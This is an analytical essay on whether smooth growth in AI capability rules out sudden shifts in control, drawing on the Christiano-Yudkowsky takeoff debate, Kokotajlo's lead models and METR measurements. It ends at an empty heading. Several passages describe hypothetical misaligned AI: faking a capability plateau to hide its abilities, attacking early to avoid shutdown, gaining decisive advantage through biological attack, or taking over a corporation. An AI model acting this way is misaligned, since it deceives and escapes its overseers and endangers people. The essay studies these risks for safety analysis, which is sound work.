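# Continuous AI progress and sudden shifts in who is in control

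## What is the difference between smooth growth in capability and smooth change in control?

Many researchers expect each new artificial intelligence (AI) system to be slightly better than the last. Even if they are right, control over events could change hands suddenly. People often assume that answering whether capability will grow smoothly also answers whether control will shift smoothly.

Suppose the water behind an earth dam is a metre below the top and rising two centimetres an hour. The valley below stays dry for fifty hours. Then water starts to run over the top and cuts a channel into the earth. As the channel deepens, more water comes through and cuts it faster, and by the next morning the dam may be gone. The rain never got heavier, and anyone reading the gauge would have seen much the same rise each hour until the valley flooded.

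In AI, the water level corresponds to capability, or what AI systems can do. The flood would be a change in who decides what happens, with one state prevailing over the others, a company over its government, or AI systems over the people who run them. The last possibility mostly concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People who expect smooth progress often find it reassuring, with some reason. *Continuity Assumptions*, an online essay from 2022, argues that if systems improve in small steps, some will have deceptive tendencies but be bad at deception, and developers can learn from those before they meet one that is good at it. It also grants that humans could end up powerless even if developers align individual systems almost perfectly.

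Four quantities connect a research budget to a change of control. Inputs are the computing power, money and research effort used to build AI. Capability is what the resulting systems can do, as shown by tests or by the work they complete. Relative strength is how one actor compares with its rivals. Strategic position is how far an actor can determine outcomes when others oppose it.

Smooth growth in inputs does not guarantee smooth growth in capability, or smooth change in relative strength. Inputs and capability have tracked each other fairly closely so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes the "scaling laws" behind this, under which each doubling of an input such as computing power brings a consistent fractional improvement in performance. Capability and relative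 strength diverge much more easily. For example, if two rival laboratories both double what their systems can do, their relative strength stays the same.

The size of a lead also depends on whether it is measured in time or in capability. If two laboratories' systems improve fourfold a year on some agreed scale, and one laboratory is six months ahead, its systems are twice as strong as its rival's and remain so. If progress speeds up to sixteenfold a year, a six-month lead makes them four times as strong. But the lead in time may shrink. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares two rivals to identical cars accelerating up a ramp on to a motorway. The distance between them grows while the gap in seconds stays fixed. If 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as it would if most new ideas were public, the gap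 in seconds shrinks dramatically, although the gap in distance still grows slightly. Kokotajlo had earlier treated the two kinds of lead as the same, and he withdrew a central argument when he noticed the mistake.

Strategic position then depends on relative strength. Write R for an actor's strength divided by the strength of whoever opposes it, and P for its strategic position, so that P = f(R). The speed at which position changes is the slope of f multiplied by the speed at which relative strength changes:

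dP/dt = f′(R) · dR/dt

Slow growth in strength changes position slowly where the curve relating the two has a gentle slope, and quickly where the slope is steep. The slope is steep in tug-of-war, where a team that pulls one percent harder than the other will win the match, given time. Researchers who study conflict have proposed several formulas for this curve. Measuring strength with a single number is a simplification. One reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" advantage, spread over many capabilities, from a "tall" one, overwhelming in a single important capability, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

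### Three meanings of "continuous"

In mathematics, a continuous curve has no gaps. *Continuity Assumptions* contrasts a true step, which jumps from one value to another with nothing between, with a cliff so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. The cliff has points partway up where developers could in principle notice the slope and stop. But this sense of "continuous" rules out almost no account of AI progress. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, an entry in a wiki on AI debates, notes that one can model capability as a continuous function even in the most abrupt scenarios. Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what it is plotted against. If a system began to improve itself on a fixed stock of computers, its capability would jump vertically when plotted against computing power but follow a steep curve when plotted against time.

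A stricter definition of continuous progress compares it with past progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure well above what past progress would lead one to expect, and measures the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. By this measure, computer chess jumped a little over five years ahead in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem rare, and AI Impacts had verified around five. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Matthew Barnett defines continuous progress as progress roughly in line with extrapolation from the past. He also gives an objection to this definition. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so someone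 extrapolating in 1800 would have missed the Industrial Revolution, and whether it counts as a discontinuity depends on how far back the trend line starts.

People often want to know whether change will be slow enough for anyone to notice and respond. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* gave a hypothetical case, which he did not claim was realistic. Somebody devises a new training method that takes a system from nothing to the level of a preschool child in 24 hours, and far beyond any human in the next 24. Capability grows without a jump, but that doesn't help anyone. The essayist replied that the developer still chooses whether to train past human level, and might stop if a smaller accident had already made people wary. The commenter actually expected the change to take a year or two, which he thought was too short to solve hard safety problems while competition ruled out a pause. They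 disagreed mainly about how quickly institutions can act, which has little to do with whether capability grows smoothly.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare the time between consequential changes in deployed AI with the time people need to assess a change and respond adequately. Trouble becomes more likely when changes arrive faster than people can respond to them. They add that it is not inevitable, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may delay deployment until better controls are ready.

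Much of the reassurance in the word "continuous" comes from confusing these meanings. Evidence that AI will stay on its trend line doesn't show that a legislature can keep up, because that depends on how steep the line is. The most useful definition of continuous growth is therefore growth without large jumps, which may still be very fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of a forecasting model, compares this to Mount Everest, whose face rises gradually from one millimetre to the next but is still a bad place to ski.

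### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Barnett collected about a dozen precise definitions, and most of the discussion uses two of them.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff by capability, measuring the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than contemporary humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead used the world economy. On his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it does not. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year a doubling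 takes more than two decades. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be a greater upheaval than any in economic history. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* rightly argues that the word is misleading, because a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

The two definitions can classify the same events in opposite ways. Sarma and colleagues point to the case in which capability grows quickly inside laboratories before companies deploy it, so the economy barely changes. A takeoff could then be fast by Bostrom's definition, while Christiano's measure would not show it until later. In a report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, the researcher Tom Davidson uses a measure between the two, the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI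 that could automate all of them. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives his estimate as about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that.

None of these definitions covers who ends up in charge. Bostrom's term for that is decisive strategic advantage, a level of advantages sufficient to enable a project or actor "to achieve complete world domination". Takeoff describes how capability changes over time, while decisive strategic advantage is an extreme strategic position. Writers disagree about how closely the two are linked. According to AI Impacts, one party gaining such an advantage arguably requires some large discontinuity. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has separate columns for a discontinuity in AI development and decisive strategic advantage, and Kokotajlo's row has "No" in the first and "Yes" in the second.

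### How a smooth input can give an abrupt outcome

The simplest way is a steep response. Nothing jumps, but over a narrow range a little more of the cause produces a great deal more of the effect. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate it with the S-shaped curve

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

where u adds up the factors that make some kind of harm more likely, along with their interactions. Raise u from −6 to −4 and the result climbs from about 0.2 percent to 1.8 percent. Raise it by the same amount from −1 to 1 and the result goes from 27 percent to 73. A person who had watched only the early part of the curve would reasonably have concluded that u hardly matters. The two authors present the curve as an illustration and calibrate it to no data, so it gives no indication of where, or whether, a real threshold lies.

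Another way involves two stable states. Press slowly on a light switch and for a while almost nothing happens; then it flips, and easing the pressure does not flip it back. A short equation has the same behaviour:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system and r is an outside pressure. When r is zero, x settles at −1 or +1, depending on which side of zero it started. If r rises very slowly from zero while x rests at −1, the resting point moves up to about −0.58. When r passes roughly 0.385, that resting point disappears and x rises to about 1.15. If r then returns to 0.38, x stays near the top, and it drops again only when r falls below −0.385. This makes the shift harder to undo than a steep but reversible response, and so more worrying if control over AI works this way. There is little evidence that it does. A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* observed that the long-run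 outcome of a continuous system can change discontinuously as one of its settings varies, and thought this likely to apply to capacities such as self-improvement, but offered no measurements.

The remaining way doesn't require a special curve, only an actor that holds an advantage for a time without using it. Suppose an investor gradually buys shares in a company, passes half the votes in March, and waits until November to replace the board in an afternoon. The employees would date the change of control to November, although she could have replaced the board in March. An actor can hold the power to decide outcomes long before using it. Kokotajlo makes the same distinction for decisive strategic advantage, noting that the holder may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail through bad luck. For the same reason, a point of no return, after which a given group can no longer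 change the outcome much, may come well before the outcome itself.

An AI system could hold an advantage without anyone knowing by hiding its capabilities. One reader of *Continuity Assumptions* wondered how a developer would recognise that a misaligned system was approaching human level if the system had the incentive and ability to fake a plateau there. He described this as a scenario to consider, not a prediction. If it happened, measured capability would level off while actual capability kept rising, and developers could learn very little from the smoothness of the record.

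### How fast capability is growing

Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models, which is an input to capability, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A widely used measure of capability itself is the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that an AI system completes on its own half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a little over threefold growth a year, and it has grown faster lately. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about seventeenfold growth a year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about sevenfold growth a year, using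 a stricter version of the measure that requires success 80 percent of the time.

METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, because it assumes that the trend continues.

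None of these figures measures strategic position. A laboratory's systems may handle tasks ten times longer than last year's whether it has gained or lost ground on its rivals. The figures also leave out how well a government could resist the laboratory, or how well the laboratory could stop its own systems. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between AI capability and human control as G = C_AI − C_control, but concede that neither term has an agreed scale, so nobody can yet calculate the difference. They think no benchmark alone could show that AI had crossed a threshold of existential danger.

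## Does gradual AI progress rule out a sudden shift in control?

One influential argument does not use any such scale. It starts from the expectation that AI will improve gradually and concludes that no country, company or AI system will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Paul Christiano made this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In September 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, wrote a commentary on the essay and then debated it with Christiano in an online chat. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) both expect AI to eventually become overwhelmingly powerful, but they disagree about what the world will look like shortly before that.

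### A slightly weaker system comes first

Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already have transformed the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The owner of the incredibly intelligent AI would therefore face rivals who have something nearly as good. Christiano contrasts this with a future in which growth goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between, and whoever builds the first AGI gets a decisive strategic advantage over people who have nothing like it.

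Christiano also considers a group that could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and make enormous profits for half a year. A rival could also have spent less at an earlier date on a large military advantage, and used it to seize whatever the group had built. If every intermediate level of capability is worth something, then by the time anyone can train an AI capable of taking over, others will have AIs that are nearly as capable.

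Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The words "almost as great" are compatible with a sudden shift in control. Suppose the leading country's AI-directed forces are 5 percent stronger than the runner-up's. Christiano's reasoning explains why the gap is only 5 percent, but whether that wins a war depends on how steeply strategic position improves with relative strength, which the smoothness of progress doesn't determine. Nobody dominates if the improvement is gradual, or if other countries band together whenever one of them edges ahead. But if it is steep, control can change hands in a week, even among nearly equal contenders that have all been transformed by AI.

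### The nearly critical pile

Yudkowsky rejects an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect. He argues that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology need not have even 10 percent of the impact. He suggests that no company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value, and that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95 percent of the ideas and carried 10 percent of the transactions. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology, yet they have not got 10 percent of the way to the Moon.

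The examples support different points. A firm with most of Bezos's ideas might have done very well in a world without Amazon, so the absence of such a firm mainly shows how much a winner can take from a close competitor. That outcome depends on relative strength, and it is consistent with Christiano's view that the competitor's technology was nearly as good. The chimpanzee is a better example for Yudkowsky, because chimpanzees would have failed at spaceflight even without human competition.

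He also gives reasons why useful AI might have little effect on the world until quite late. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he points out, and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes almost nothing. The large change would come from an AI that could get round the bureaucracy. He expects the company whose AI ends the world to have the technology for a true self-driving car too, but he expects the world to end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. A misaligned AI that could hide most, but not all, of what it was doing would also have reason to wait.

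Regulation could easily keep AI out of the growth figures, and so deprive the public of the warning Christiano expects. Regulation is a weaker reason to expect a sudden shift in control, because it would not stop a rival laboratory or a foreign army from having an AI nearly as good as the leader's. Christiano also thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build the factories, robots and solar panels that AI made cheap.

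The sharpest disagreement is about self-improvement. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work like that, and gave the example of a nuclear pile. Each neutron that splits an atom frees more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. At k = 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks to about one 22,000th of its size over 10,000 generations. At k = 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold, though the two piles are almost identical. Yudkowsky says the first critical pile, at the University of Chicago, did have an almost critical predecessor an hour earlier.

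The comparison also gives Christiano something, because a pile just below the threshold is far from inert. A single neutron introduced into it produces, counting itself and all its descendants,

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons. That comes to 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. An operator who raises k slowly sees the output climb more and more steeply and can estimate where it will run away. If AI research worked in the same way, each idea from a human researcher would set off a longer and longer string of further ideas from AI systems before the process could sustain itself. That is more or less the mediocre self-improvement Christiano has in mind. How much use the warning would be depends on how quickly k rises. Yudkowsky's complaint is that people hear "before" and picture five years when it might be five days, and nothing in the mathematics of chain reactions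 settles which it would be.

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, doubts that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction fits. A chain reaction loses neutrons, but AI research has no equivalent loss, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. The important question is then how long each improvement takes. He imagines Elon Musk, made immortal and given a computer for a brain, tinkering with his own algorithms. If the first gain of one IQ point takes a year, the next might take longer, because he has already found the easy improvements, or less time, because he is slightly cleverer. An explosion requires the gain in cleverness to outweigh the growing difficulty by a good margin. On this reading, Yudkowsky's argument requires a more specific pattern, in which AI helps a little, gives no further return for a long stretch, and then becomes superintelligent.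 Alexander thinks this is possible but sees no particular evidence for it.

### Christiano's answers

In the chat that followed, Christiano put his case about feedback in terms of speed, arguing that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. If human researchers double the usefulness of AI in about a year, AI will take over the research when it could do the same on its own in about a year. He asked why it should overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. Once AI takes over the research, progress speeds up. AI doubles the productivity of the whole field, doubles it again perhaps six months later, then again after three months, and so on. Any system capable of an intelligence explosion in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, capable of one in a month, so the explosion would have started with the predecessor.

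Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the rate of AI progress well enough to compare the two speeds, and asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how quickly the quality of results or the revenue from them rises when spending stays fixed. Yudkowsky thought the first measure would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

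Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Christiano explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans by saying that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release abilities that nothing had been refining. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects them to pick up such gains as they go. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department, then sets one up and sells millions overnight. Few chief executives would wait that long to start selling. Yudkowsky grants that developers differ from evolution, but he argues that a modest change to a brain opened up many fields at once, so designs that do this exist. Developers may find one before their more limited systems have had time to transform the economy.

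Christiano's other answer was that big jumps happen where few people are trying. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, work on computer Go had just passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and even then he put the jump at something like a few years of ordinary progress. He expected trillions of dollars to have gone into AI by the time it is close to transforming the world. Where competitors are investing hundreds of billions, he said, it is hard to pull ahead, "though could still happen". He named events that would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, such as annual research spending rising from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, or people refusing to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day becoming willing.

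Yudkowsky replied the next day with an argument based on what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, things that somebody could find out but most people don't yet know. Even if trillions go into AI, he argued, the approach that matters may be a slightly different one, on which someone can spend $1 billion before anybody else has spent $100 million. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a tiny part of what the world spent on travelling machines, and AlphaGo came from a team of about 15 people using a large company's chips while other firms were putting billions into other kinds of software. Yudkowsky also argued that one company can lead a crowded field, as the chipmaker TSMC does and Intel did before it. Christiano himself had mentioned that Nvidia could sell its chips at ten times cost. He expected competitors to erode that margin, but admitted that he had already been wrong to expect Google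 to compete harder.

Some events since 2021 have supported Christiano's view. When he described a future of trillions invested in AI, Yudkowsky said that his own model nearly ruled it out. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the planned total for those four companies 77 percent above the year before. Not all of that is for AI, but it looks much more like the crowded field Christiano described than a neglected one. The length of task that AI systems can complete has also risen along a fairly regular, though accelerating, curve. None of this tests what happens at the end, because Yudkowsky's account allows for any amount of ordinary progress beforehand. Both men had trouble finding predictions on which they differed. Astral Codex Ten points out that steady growth looks the same whether or not sudden death follows, until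 the death happens.

The investment data therefore bear on only part of each man's argument. Christiano's argument requires the whole frontier to be crowded, including whatever approach turns out to matter, and the second-best systems to be useful for defence as well as profitable. Yudkowsky's requires a stretch in which added capability has little effect on the balance of power, followed closely by a point at which it has a huge one. If several laboratories reached that point in the same month, the change would still be abrupt, though no single company would gain much over the others. If the systems were misaligned, it would make little difference to everyone else which laboratory they came from.

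In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala points out that an AI might not need to be far ahead of humanity in general to gain a decisive advantage. It needs some offensive capability that beats the matching human defence. His example is an AI that is only moderately good at logistics and production but better at biological attack than people are at defending against it. He cites the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers tend to benefit from new technology sooner than defenders, and that a defender has to succeed every time. Schneier adds that society has mostly won anyway, because attackers could not do enough damage. If attack is easier, a small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, even if overall capability is growing quite smoothly when the edge appears.

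Sotala also describes what would hold such an AI back. It would gain nothing by destroying the economy that runs the power stations if it could not run them itself. If its goals depended on people now alive, it would have to find gentler methods, which probably take more skill. If it expected humans to shut it down, it might risk attacking before it was ready. So how capable an AI must be before an attack makes sense depends on its goals and how threatened it is. Sotala offers a scenario and some considerations, but no data. Still, Christiano's claim that the runner-up will have nearly equal military power does not rule out this scenario, because a rival can match the leader in almost every area and lack the one defence that matters.

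### Could a lead of a few months be enough?

Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly argued about whether anyone could leap ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed for the sake of argument that nobody would, and that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, as Christiano had forecast. He still estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

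His evidence comes from military history. He measures military strength with chess's Elo rating, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was around 400 points above Poland and probably 400 above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Fighter pilots facing aircraft thirty years older would be limited only by their ammunition. He concludes that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. If progress ran ten to a hundred times faster, a thirty-year lead would shrink to between three years and just under four months.

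Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and the ratings are guesses. Applying a comparison between countries to AI companies is also a leap. Germany in 1939 had thirty years of improvements in its steelworks, training and railways as well as its designs, whereas an AI company three years ahead in software would still depend on the same physical technology and infrastructure as everyone else.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how one project could get so far ahead without producing more new ideas than the rest of the world combined. Every project makes discoveries, either publishes them or keeps them secret, and can use all the published ones plus its own secrets. The project with the most secrets then has the most ideas to work with. If ideas help to find more ideas, it pulls away from the second-best project, even though everybody else together discovers far more. Spies may not close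 the gap quickly, since the Soviet Union had them inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. The leading project may not need to make a profit either, since DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company at the time. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks much more than one laboratory does.

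In his scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, and leaks and sales cut its lead to six months midway. He equates those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress by then to be 30 to 300 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, three times the speed he assumed at the start. At the original 10 to 100 times, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the lower part of that range is well short of his thirty years.

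Kokotajlo later withdrew the part of his argument about keeping a lead, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He argued that public discoveries speed up both the leading project and its rival, closing most of the time gap between them.

Suppose a laboratory gains access to 100 useful ideas a year, and the leader has 100 that its rival lacks, which is a lead of one year. Then AI speeds everything up tenfold. The leader now gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public and 100 are its own. Suppose also that the rival discovers nothing for itself, which favours the leader. After a year the leader is 200 ideas ahead, twice as many as before. But the rival now absorbs 900 ideas a year, so it can gain 200 in less than three months. To stay a full year in front, the leader would have to be 900 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo says that holding a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff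 is almost as hard as it would have been to stretch a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive, and that a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. A reader asked whether power might come from the lead in ideas, which grows, and not from the lead in time, which shrinks. Kokotajlo said maybe, and called his model "a bit janky". The reader's version seems more sensible, because an army fights with the weapons it has, however long its opponent would need to copy them. But it doesn't support the original claim, because the leader in the example above ends up 200 ideas ahead, while thirty years of progress at the old rate would be 3,000 ideas.

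In the exchange, Christiano conceded that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He did not think the same of smaller entities such as companies. One reason for the difference is that a company that keeps its inventions to itself loses the revenue from selling them, and competitors who do sell may outgrow it. A state can tax the whole economy and spend the proceeds on a secret project for as long as its citizens tolerate it.

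Kokotajlo replied that the two of them might have been talking past each other. He had pictured a corporation taking over the US government, not going to war with the United States. It would do this through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology, "and maybe some skullduggery", usually after AI systems it had built or bought had taken over the corporation itself. History has many cases of a small group gaining control of a large organisation and, with it, the organisation's strength. Such a group needs an advantage over the people inside the organisation who could stop it, and that advantage may be much smaller than the one it would need over the rest of the world.

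### What a few months are worth

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, returned to the question in 2026, looking at actual companies. She regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, and says that for about two years Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been only a few months apart on the capabilities that matter. She gives no measurements, and the systems companies keep for internal use may be closer together or further apart than the ones they sell.

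She worries that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, that same gap in time will become a much larger gap in capability. She thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead, around the time when AI matches human researchers, will quickly develop superhuman AI vastly more powerful than anything its competitors have. Governments might end up relying on that company for their own protection.

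The arithmetic is simple. If capability doubles every d months and the leader is L months ahead, its systems are 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's. For a lead of four months:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 2 weeks | about 400 times |

The top row uses METR's estimate of the pace from 2019 to 2025, and the second is close to the UK AI Security Institute's more recent estimate. At present speeds, a company four months ahead has systems that can handle tasks perhaps twice as long as its rivals' systems can. If the length of task that systems can handle doubled every month, the same lead would make that difference sixteenfold.

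All the rows assume that the lead stays at four months, and Kokotajlo's retraction gives a reason to think it might not. If the doubling time and the lead both fall from four months to one, the leader is still exactly twice as capable as the follower. The capability gap widens only if the doubling time shrinks faster than the lead does, which depends on how much of the progress is shared. A good deal is shared now, because researchers publish, change employers and study each other's products. Cotra's feedback loop would reduce that share, because research done by a company's own AI systems on its own computers is about as easy to keep private as research can be. So Cotra can be right about a takeoff driven by automated research even though Kokotajlo was right to withdraw his argument about one driven by public discoveries.

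Christiano's own figures support the same conclusion. If progress accelerates smoothly, with successive doublings taking 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, the total never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings there are. No real process would continue forever, since computers and electricity would run short. But a rival following the same path four months behind would still be in the middle of its third doubling when the leader was finishing its last ones, around month 24. Each system would have a slightly weaker predecessor, as Christiano said it would, but the leader would pass through many of them in the time its rival took to build one.

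The leader's advantage might not last. Suppose capability doubles every four months, then every month for half a year, then every four months again because the easy gains have run out. A rival follows the same path four months behind. The leader's advantage grows from twofold to sixteenfold, stays there for two months, and is back to twofold ten months after the speedup began. It is above fourfold for a little over seven months. A leader that wanted to exploit its position would have to do so in that period, because afterwards its rival would be as close behind as before.

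A sixteenfold advantage may not be enough to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that even winning the race to AGI would bring complete domination over the losers. If it did not, they note, the winner could not dominate the other nations, at least not all of them together, and they might catch up in time. One argument for this doubt is that a rival one step behind has whatever the leader had one step ago. For the leader to prevail, its gain from that last step must be enough to overcome opponents who have everything that came before it, which is much harder than overcoming people with no advanced AI. Total progress may therefore be enormous without any single step being decisive.

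That defence holds as long as the rival is only one step behind. Suppose, reusing Kokotajlo's chess ratings, that each doubling of capability is worth 100 Elo points (an invented figure). A leader twice as capable as its rival then wins 64 percent of the time, and no sensible government would start a war with those odds. A leader sixteen times as capable is four steps ahead and wins 91 percent of the time. The steps are all the same size, but acceleration has put more of them between the two sides, and the small advantages add up. If a doubling were worth only 20 points, a sixteenfold lead would win 61 percent of the time and the doubters would be right. Nobody knows how many points a doubling is worth, and the number surely differs between tasks such as finding flaws in software and sinking submarines.

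Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of racing, because a nation that believes AGI will give its adversary a decisive strategic advantage has an incentive to attack before the adversary gets it. This incentive exists even if the belief is false. The danger is greatest when the adversary cannot credibly promise not to use the advantage.

Cotra would like to stop any one company from gaining that much power. Keeping several companies at the same level is one option, but she thinks it would be hard to engineer, and a tighter race leaves developers less slack to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two rules, and an outside body would need to check compliance with both. One would require AI companies to train their models to obey the law, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do something else. The other would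 require companies to offer for sale any model that they use internally. Rivals could then buy the same AI researchers that the leader uses, though perhaps not as many, and more of the progress would again be shared.

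## Do smooth gains in AI systems lead to sudden jumps in results?

In several tests and games, fairly steady improvement has led to a sudden change in results. Researchers can rerun these, whereas they cannot rerun a war to find out how much difference doubling capability makes. The simplest cause of a sudden change is a task with many steps, where failing one step ruins the whole.

Suppose a job has n steps, a system gets each one right with probability p, and success at one step has no bearing on the next. The chance of finishing the job is then pⁿ. With 32 steps, that gives:

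| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19.4% |
| 98% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 72.5% |

When a long task succeeds only if every step does, raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 91 percent adds about one and a half percentage points to the chance of finishing, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent adds 20. Between 90 and 99 percent, scores for individual steps improve slightly, but a customer who needs the finished task sees a useless system become one that succeeds nearly three times out of four.

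Longer tasks require more reliable steps. To have a 50 percent chance of finishing a 32-step task, a system needs to get each step right about 97.9 percent of the time. For a 320-step task, it needs about 99.8 percent. If the chance of error per step is a small number e, a system can complete about 0.69/e steps half the time, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete. The steady doubling in task length that METR and the UK AI Security Institute have measured is therefore roughly what one would expect if error rates kept halving, provided that long tasks are made of the same kind of steps as short ones.

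Cutting the error rate per step from 8 percent to 4, 2 and then 1 percent raises the chance of finishing the 32-step job from 7 percent to 27, 52 and then 72 percent. If each halving took four months, the system would take a year to go from rarely finishing the job to usually finishing it. That change is fast but not sudden, and a developer who measured the error rate could anticipate it.

### Repairing mistakes

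The formula treats every error as fatal, but often a system can notice a mistake and put it right. If it repairs a share c of its errors, its effective reliability at each step is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)

A system that gets 90 percent of steps right and repairs half of its errors does as well as one that gets 95 percent right. If it repairs four-fifths of its errors, it matches a 98 percent system, and if it repairs nine-tenths, it matches a 99 percent system. So the table also describes a system that gets better at checking its work while its skill at each step stays the same.

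Retries have a similar effect. If each try at a step is 90 percent reliable, allowing two tries per step raises the chance of finishing from 3 percent to 72 percent, and allowing three raises it to 97 percent. Retries help only if the failure is visible, does no lasting harm and happened by chance. If a system can't do step 20, its success rate stays at zero however often it tries and however reliable it becomes at the other steps. When it acquires the missing skill, the rate jumps to whatever the other steps allow. That change is more abrupt than anything in the table, and a rising average gives less warning of it.

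Whether a mistake is fatal can also depend on an opponent. A burglar in an empty building can try every key on the ring, but if a guard is within earshot, the first wrong key may get the burglar caught. An AI system that does well when mistakes have no consequences could do far worse against an alert defender, even with the same skills.

### A simulated network attack

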